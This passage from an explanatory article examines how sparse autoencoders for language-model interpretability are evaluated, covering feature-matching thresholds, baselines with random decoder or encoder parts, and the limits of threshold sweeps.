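At 0.93, latent P matches both features, so neither pair is exclusive. Under exclusive matching, the score can therefore peak in the middle of the threshold range, and a falling score at looser thresholds does not mean the code has a mistake.

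In another experiment, Peng and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on different collections of text. The autoencoders shared between 26% and 59% of their directions under maximum matching, and between 25% and 57% under exclusive matching. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. It shared at most 15% of its directions between collections under either rule, so the choice of rule matters less here than the choice of method.

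Training settings had a larger effect. When Peng and colleagues replaced the 4,096-latent Gemini autoencoder with one that kept 128 latents active instead of 32, the share of persistent directions fell from 72.6% to 58.7% at the same threshold.

### Baselines with random parts

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat in a large model. In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a harder one, which trains an autoencoder normally except that some of its parts must stay random. If a score really measures whether the autoencoder has found the model's features, such an autoencoder should do badly. The study used three versions:

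- In the frozen decoder, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, so the autoencoder cannot learn which inputs each latent responds to, apart from adjusting how strong a response must be.

The researchers compared these with fully trained autoencoders on several common tests. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent fires. The probing test measures how well a single latent identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story. The causal editing test involves changing latents to alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

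In the headline results, the random baselines scored close to full training: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures do not all come from the same baseline. The next table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, using the better of two ways to draw the random values for each baseline.

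| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong, because no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but is far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite. Across all models and layers, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds per version, the differences that were not significant could still be real but too small to detect.

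Guessing would give a probing score of 0.50, and an autoencoder with random directions can get much of the way from there to 0.72. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will be related to almost any concept by chance. A paper that reports such a score should therefore include a baseline that chooses from the same number of latents.

The study argues that soft-frozen latents are extremely unlikely to line up with a given feature, because the probability that the feature lies within reach of any of them is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is true of an exact match, but a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can turn toward it until their cosine is 0.6 and still stay within the limit. It would then count as matching the feature at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

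A further experiment suggests that this partial alignment is not the main explanation. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the latents could barely move, and such a latent could reach a cosine of only 0.31 with the feature. Most of the performance still remained, with the probing score falling from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

### Problems that a sweep cannot repair

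Varying the threshold changes how researchers compare a method's marks with the reference, but not the reference itself. Suppose a researcher estimates a feature's direction from example prompts and is off by 20°. A latent that points exactly along the true feature has a cosine of 0.94 with the estimate, while a latent from a second method that makes the same mistake as the researcher has a cosine of 1. Both latents match at every threshold up to 0.94, but above that only the wrong one does. Both also score far above chance, so comparing them with a random baseline doesn't reveal the error.

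Varying one criterion's threshold can also fail to reveal a success that another kind of criterion would detect. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every training run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders had still recovered much of the plane, but each run divided it into different directions. A criterion that compares whole subspaces could show this, but changing the cosine threshold would not, because cosine similarity compares individual directions.

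A sweep also cannot undo a choice that researchers made after seeing the results. In the four-model example, someone who preferred method B could publish the average over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80, and someone who preferred method A could publish the average from 0.70 to 0.95. Publishing the full curve makes a selective choice of range easy to spot. It does not show whether the researchers also tried and dropped a different reference, unit or similarity measure, so they need to fix all the criteria in advance. If they have already seen the results, they can still fix the criteria and apply them to new models.
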